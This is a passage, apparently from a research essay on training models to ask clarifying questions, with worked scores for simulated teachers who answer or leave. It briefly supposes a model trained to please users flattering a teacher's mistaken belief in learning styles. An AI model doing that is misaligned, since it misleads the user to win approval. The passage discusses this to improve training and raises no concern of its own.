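These methods are promising, but they mostly teach a model to work out what someone wants, and a teacher with a false belief also needs accurate information. A model trained only to satisfy the teacher might find out that they love learning styles and then praise the plan. The training would have to score the final reply on its accuracy rather than on how much the user liked it.

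The simulated users were also more patient than real ones, since they answered what the model asked. A developer could instead simulate 100 teachers in the proportions used above, with some giving vague answers and some leaving instead of answering. If 5% left and the rest answered clearly, the model would score about 9.1 by asking and 7.8 with the branching answer, so it should learn to ask. If 25% left, asking would score only 7.2, so it should learn to answer straight away. A model trained only on simulated users who stay would ask in both cases.
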